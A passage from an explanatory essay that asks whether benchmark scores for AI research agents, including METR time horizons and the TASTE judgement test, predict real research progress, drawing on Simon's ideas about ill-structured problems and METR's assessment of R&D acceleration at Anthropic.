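| Proposed a fix that beat the best existing method | 11% | 76% |

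The human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which select for new methods that work, whereas the agents' studies went through no such selection. The agents also got as much credit for negative results as for positive ones, so they had less reason to keep working until they had a fix. Only 23% of all their studies supported the main hypothesis. A fairer comparison would use unselected human preprints on continual learning, and would probably find a smaller gap.

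The gap probably would not disappear, though. In most of their studies, the agents diagnosed a problem in a testbed they had built themselves but did not try to solve it. Where people and agents had asked the same question, only the people turned their answer into a method or benchmark others could use. Maier also describes controlled trials in which agents that could see one another's scores copied an early leader instead of exploring. The agents in the shadow evaluation had no rivals to copy, yet they gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, so competition is unlikely to be the only cause.

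## Whether the scores predict success in real research

In nearly every testbed, somebody else has chosen the question before the agent starts. In the lake task, the agent is told to find how fast the surface warmed, but a scientist might start with only a report that the lake's trout are disappearing. The scientist has to guess that temperature is worth studying, when the cause could also be farm fertiliser or overfishing, and then decide what evidence would settle the matter. A warming trend would not be enough if trout were also disappearing from nearby lakes that had stayed cool. The scientist also has to judge when to stop, since there is no reference answer to match.

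An agent that is given a goal makes none of these decisions. If they make up much of research, an agent could score very well in testbeds and still achieve little in a laboratory.

### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, examined this difference in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). He considered a problem well structured if it has a definite test for a solution and a mechanical way to apply it, and if the solver can represent the starting point, the goal and the possible steps between them. All of this must take a practical amount of computing. The lake task meets these conditions, but designing a house does not, because the client cannot give the architect a complete test for a good house and nobody could list all the possible designs.

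Simon thought the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems was vague, and that most problems are ill structured until somebody prepares them for a solver. Architects do this preparation as they work. Choosing a general layout raises the smaller, fairly well-structured problem of how to heat the building, and solving that raises others. Simon therefore saw no reason to think AI would need fundamentally new methods for ill-structured problems. If this is right, skill at tasks with a stated goal should carry over to research, as long as the agent can also break a vague problem into such tasks.

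Simon also helped build BACON, a program that looks for laws in tables of numbers. Langley, Simon and colleagues describe it in *Scientific Discovery* (1987). If two quantities rise together, BACON divides one by the other. If one rises while the other falls, it multiplies them. It stops when it finds a combination that stays constant. The table shows these rules applied to the planets, with distances from the Sun relative to the Earth's and periods (the time a planet takes to go round the Sun) in years.

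| Planet | Distance D | Period P | D ÷ P | D² ÷ P | D³ ÷ P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program divides D by P. D ÷ P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D² ÷ P. D² ÷ P rises as D ÷ P falls, so it multiplies these and gets D³ ÷ P², which is the same for every planet, as Kepler's third law states.

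In *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992), Chalmers, French and Hofstadter objected that BACON had received its data already in the right form. They thought Kepler might have needed a few hours, rather than 13 years, if he had been given a list of each planet's distance and period and told to find an equation relating the two. But Kepler had to work out that these were the quantities to compare, and he pursued other ideas first, such as fitting the planets' orbits around nested geometric solids.

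Qin and Simon (1990) gave 14 people the planets' distances and periods without saying what the numbers meant, and four found Kepler's law. Those four searched in much the same way as the program BACON, as Simon argued. But if four in 14 people can find the law from two columns of numbers, much of Kepler's achievement must have been in arriving at those columns.

A defender of testbeds can reply that scientists also inherit their questions. Kepler inherited Tycho Brahe's observations, and the puzzle of how the planets move was far older than either of them. Supervisors often choose their doctoral students' topics, and nobody thinks less of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because Fermat posed the problem.

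This is a good reply about choosing questions, but it doesn't cover the decisions that come after. A student who is given a question still has to decide what evidence would answer it and when an approach has failed. The agents in the shadow evaluations were also given their questions, and they went wrong on those later decisions.

### Tests of judgement

Some testers have tried to measure judgement directly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and a model has to choose one from each pair. The best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing.

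The gap between the best model and humans is probably real, but it is less certain that the model did better than chance. Sixty per cent of 92 pairs is about 55, and a model that guessed at random would get at least that many right about 4% of the time. If ten models had guessed independently, at least one would have got 55 or more right about a third of the time.

Newer models have shown no clear improvement at choosing proposals. In November, Sarah Wang (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two other recent models scored near chance. With 92 pairs, any score from about 40% to 60% is compatible with guessing, so a score slightly below 50% does not show that a model prefers worse proposals. Over the same period, agents improved quickly on tasks with a fixed metric, which suggests that the two kinds of test measure different abilities.

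However, *TASTE* measures agreement with experts, not success. The experts' choices are predictions about which research will turn out to be valuable, and experts can be wrong. Carrying out both proposals in each pair and comparing the results would be a stronger test, but it would require funding 184 research projects.

Evaluators have also seen poor judgement while watching agents work. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June, the model solved some software tasks that no earlier public model had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

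### How METR estimates time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast agents are improving. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost its graph, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

To estimate a horizon, METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and measures or estimates how long a skilled person takes on each. Agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

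ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h ÷ t)

Here h is the agent's time horizon and β is how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. Suppose an agent has a horizon of eight hours and β is 0.6. Its predicted chance of success is 86% on a one-hour task and 14% on a 64-hour task, and it reaches 80% only on tasks of about 1.6 hours or less. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent can reliably do a day's work, or that it takes eight hours to do it.

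The estimates depend on which tasks METR includes. In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and removed or corrected some that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to game. These changes altered the estimated growth rate.

| Period | Doubling time with the old tasks | Doubling time with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days, using old estimates for the earliest models |
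| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Long tasks are the hardest to time. The new set had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of them and had to estimate the rest. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work, or $480,000 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers.

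With few long tasks, the estimates for the best agents became very uncertain. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called this prediction much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. But the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result was also compatible with hardly any progress since Claude Opus 4.5, which had reached about five hours.

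Errors in the human times also affect the measured horizons. METR uses the average time of the people who succeeded and treats it as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 27 hours could really be 12 or 62 hours.

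The doubling time is much more robust. It changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the human times by the same number scales every horizon equally and doesn't affect the growth rate. One untested source of bias is that METR may have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the growth rate too.

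Another difficulty is that doubling the time a task takes a human does not always make it harder for an AI by the same amount, as METR's curve assumes it does. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks hardly got harder for AI between about two and 30 minutes of human time, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

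In METR's January figures, an early version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet an hour. About three of the four doublings between them fell in the easy range. Later models have had to improve in the harder range, so if their horizons are still doubling as quickly, their underlying ability may be growing faster than before. The re-analysis includes too few tasks of several days to show whether this continues at that length.

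### METR's update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reports METR's results for newer models and harder tasks. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months (110 days). The models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. January's doubling time for the period since 2024 was shorter, at 89 days, but the tasks have changed, so the difference does not establish a slowdown.

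The results were weaker on work that needs judgement. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. In another test, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

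The models are improving at designing tests, though. METR described the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar was fairly low. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Measuring a time horizon requires a clear line between success and failure, but a design for a new test can be partly good, or good for a purpose the scorer did not have in mind.

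Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers who ran the shadow evaluations, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on them. But the tests measure pieces of judgement separately, so an agent that scores well at rating other people's arguments might still fail to notice the weakness in its own.

### How to test whether scores predict outcomes

A test has predictive validity if its scores predict how well the agent will later perform in real use. Caban treats this as a form of criterion validity. To check it for a research testbed, somebody would have to score several agents, give the same agents real research projects and compare the two sets of results. The comparison should include different agents tested at the same time and successive agents tested over several years.

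The scores would be more convincing as predictors if, among agents released in the same month, those with higher scores also did better research. A comparison over time is not enough, because nearly all measures of AI ability have risen together. For example, scores on a spelling test would probably have risen between 2023 and 2026, as did the number of theorems that AI proved, but that would not make the test a good way to choose a research agent. The testbed should also predict success in research better than a general measure does, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

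The main difficulty is that only a few leading agents exist at any one time. With eight agents, the correlation between scores and outcomes has to be above about 0.71 to be statistically significant, compared with 0.44 for 20 agents. If the agents' scores are all close to the maximum, even a good test may show no correlation.

The testers would also need about 90 projects per agent to distinguish an agent that succeeds 30% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time. At the $3,000 in model credits that Kirgis and colleagues allowed per project, the 180 projects would cost $540,000, not counting experiments and expert reviewers.

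Anyone testing whether the scores predict success in real research would have to decide what counts as success. Acceptance by a conference is a quick measure but depends a lot on luck. Waiting to see if other scientists confirm and use a result is more reliable, but by then the agent will be obsolete. Learning whether the scores predicted its success could still be useful, because the same test might predict the performance of later agents, as long as nobody had tuned them to it.

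Nobody seems to have published a study like this for research agents. The available evidence covers parts of the question.

### Scores compared with real work

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people worked with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. METR assigned the models at random and gave each person eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

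The stronger model was therefore more useful to people, as its test results would suggest. But comparing two models gives only one data point, and the script's running time is a fixed metric. The pilot shows that a model's ability on tasks with a fixed metric carries over to people working with it on another such task, but not whether the model would help them choose what to work on.

In an earlier METR trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced software developers did 246 tasks from their own projects, some with AI and some without. They took about 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them faster. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reproduced the 19% figure but found that, with a method better suited to such a small group, the confidence interval runs from −0.2% to 41.6%. The slowdown may therefore have been due to chance, though a large speed-up is unlikely. In a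 follow-up in late 2025, returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, but there were only nine of them, and METR warned that they might not be typical.

OpenAI has published figures on tasks from its own research. In November, its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, which means running a trained model.

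The 46% figure corresponds to a 50% horizon of perhaps two to three hours, far below the 27 hours that METR measured for the best public model. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but the gap is still too large to ignore. Even from three hours, reaching 27 takes more than three doublings.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap is even larger when agents have to succeed 80% of the time. For the same model, Naam puts the benchmark-based horizon at 33 times the one OpenAI sees in its own work, and 41 times in a similar comparison for Google. The gap at OpenAI also widened between June and October. However, the benchmark-based horizons are Naam's extrapolations from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not METR's measurements, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation.

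Another possible explanation is that some tasks at OpenAI were impossible. If no one could do 15% of them, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so it might have a very short 80% horizon even if it were good at the work. METR removes tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring, but an employee may still give an agent a vague request. A scientist who wants to know what agents can do with ordinary requests should count failures on such requests, while someone studying the agents' technical skill might leave them out.

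Time horizons seem to be a poor guide to how long a task an agent can handle in a real laboratory. They may still be useful for ranking models, but OpenAI's figures do not test this, because they do not compare different companies' agents on the same work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If agents are good at research, a laboratory that uses them heavily should make faster progress. The closest evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. It examines a real research organisation instead of a set of tasks, and METR had access to data that outsiders rarely see.

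The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

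The main published measurement is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
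| Analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the last figure. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's figure would be the better guide.

A rise in speed does not show that AI caused it, since a company can also speed up by hiring more people or buying more computers. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and the effects of the different causes add together, the pace without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration when it began in late 2025.

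Outsiders cannot check the most important parts of the argument. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material. METR writes that much of this material has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement.

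The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the earlier pace of progress. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. That figure is too uncertain to show whether the company had reached a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

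A more basic problem with using the assessment to test prediction is that the outcome METR could report is another set of benchmark scores. If agents that are good at well-specified tasks help build models that are better at such tasks, that is real engineering progress, but it does not show that the agents or their successors can choose good questions. The study also covers only one company over one period and does not compare agents with high and low scores.

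Some people who knew the test results well did not foresee the finding either. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz had expected more and was not surprised. Because informed people can draw such different forecasts from the same scores, the scores alone are not much help in predicting how fast a laboratory will advance.

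### Does a laboratory need what testbeds omit?

At the leading laboratories, people still make many of the decisions that testbeds leave out. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. A laboratory can therefore work much faster with agents that lack good judgement, as long as its staff provide that judgement.

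How much agents can speed up research depends on how much of the work is judgement. If researchers spent a fifth of their time on decisions that agents cannot help with, they would become at most five times as productive, even if agents made everything else instantaneous. A tenfold gain would require those decisions to take no more than a tenth of their time.

Cotra estimates that the gain at Anthropic may already be about tenfold. The estimate starts from METR's finding that overall progress has doubled. Progress comes partly from using more computing power and partly from better methods, so if only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

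rate of discovery = √(labour × computing)

With the same computing power, making discoveries two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times because easy discoveries run out sooner when progress is faster. Anthropic's staff have informally reported their own gain as about 12 times.

The result depends heavily on the square root, which assumes that labour and computing matter equally. Under that assumption, if discovery is 2.5 times as fast, labour must have risen 6.25-fold. If labour's exponent is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the rise is only 3.7-fold, and if it is 0.3, the rise is about 21-fold. The staff's reports are weak evidence for any of these numbers, because the developers in the 2025 trial believed AI had saved them time when it probably had not. But if the true gain is anywhere near tenfold, either judgement takes up little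 of a researcher's time or AI is already helping with it.

Research on AI may also need less judgement than other research. Many of its questions have a metric, such as a model's error, and small experiments finish quickly, so a team that can't tell which of 20 ideas is best can often try all 20. The agents that beat experts on fixed metrics worked largely this way.

Laboratories can't test every idea when each experiment takes a lot of computing. Suppose agents produce 100 pairs of ideas, exactly one idea in each pair works, and the laboratory can test only one from each. If people and the best model chose correctly as often as they agreed with the labels in *TASTE*, people would find 77 working ideas and the model would find 60. Choosing at random would yield about 50. People would find 28% more working ideas than the model with the same amount of computing.

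To do research without people, agents would need the abilities they now lack, or enough computing power to make up for their absence. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Neither the time horizon nor a score like REE's would be enough to show that OpenAI had succeeded, since an excellent intern could do equally well on both.

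The abilities that testbeds don't measure probably matter more in the rest of science, because many experiments are too slow for a laboratory to try every idea. Agents that have sped up work at Anthropic might therefore speed up a biology laboratory much less, even if they scored just as high on biology tasks.
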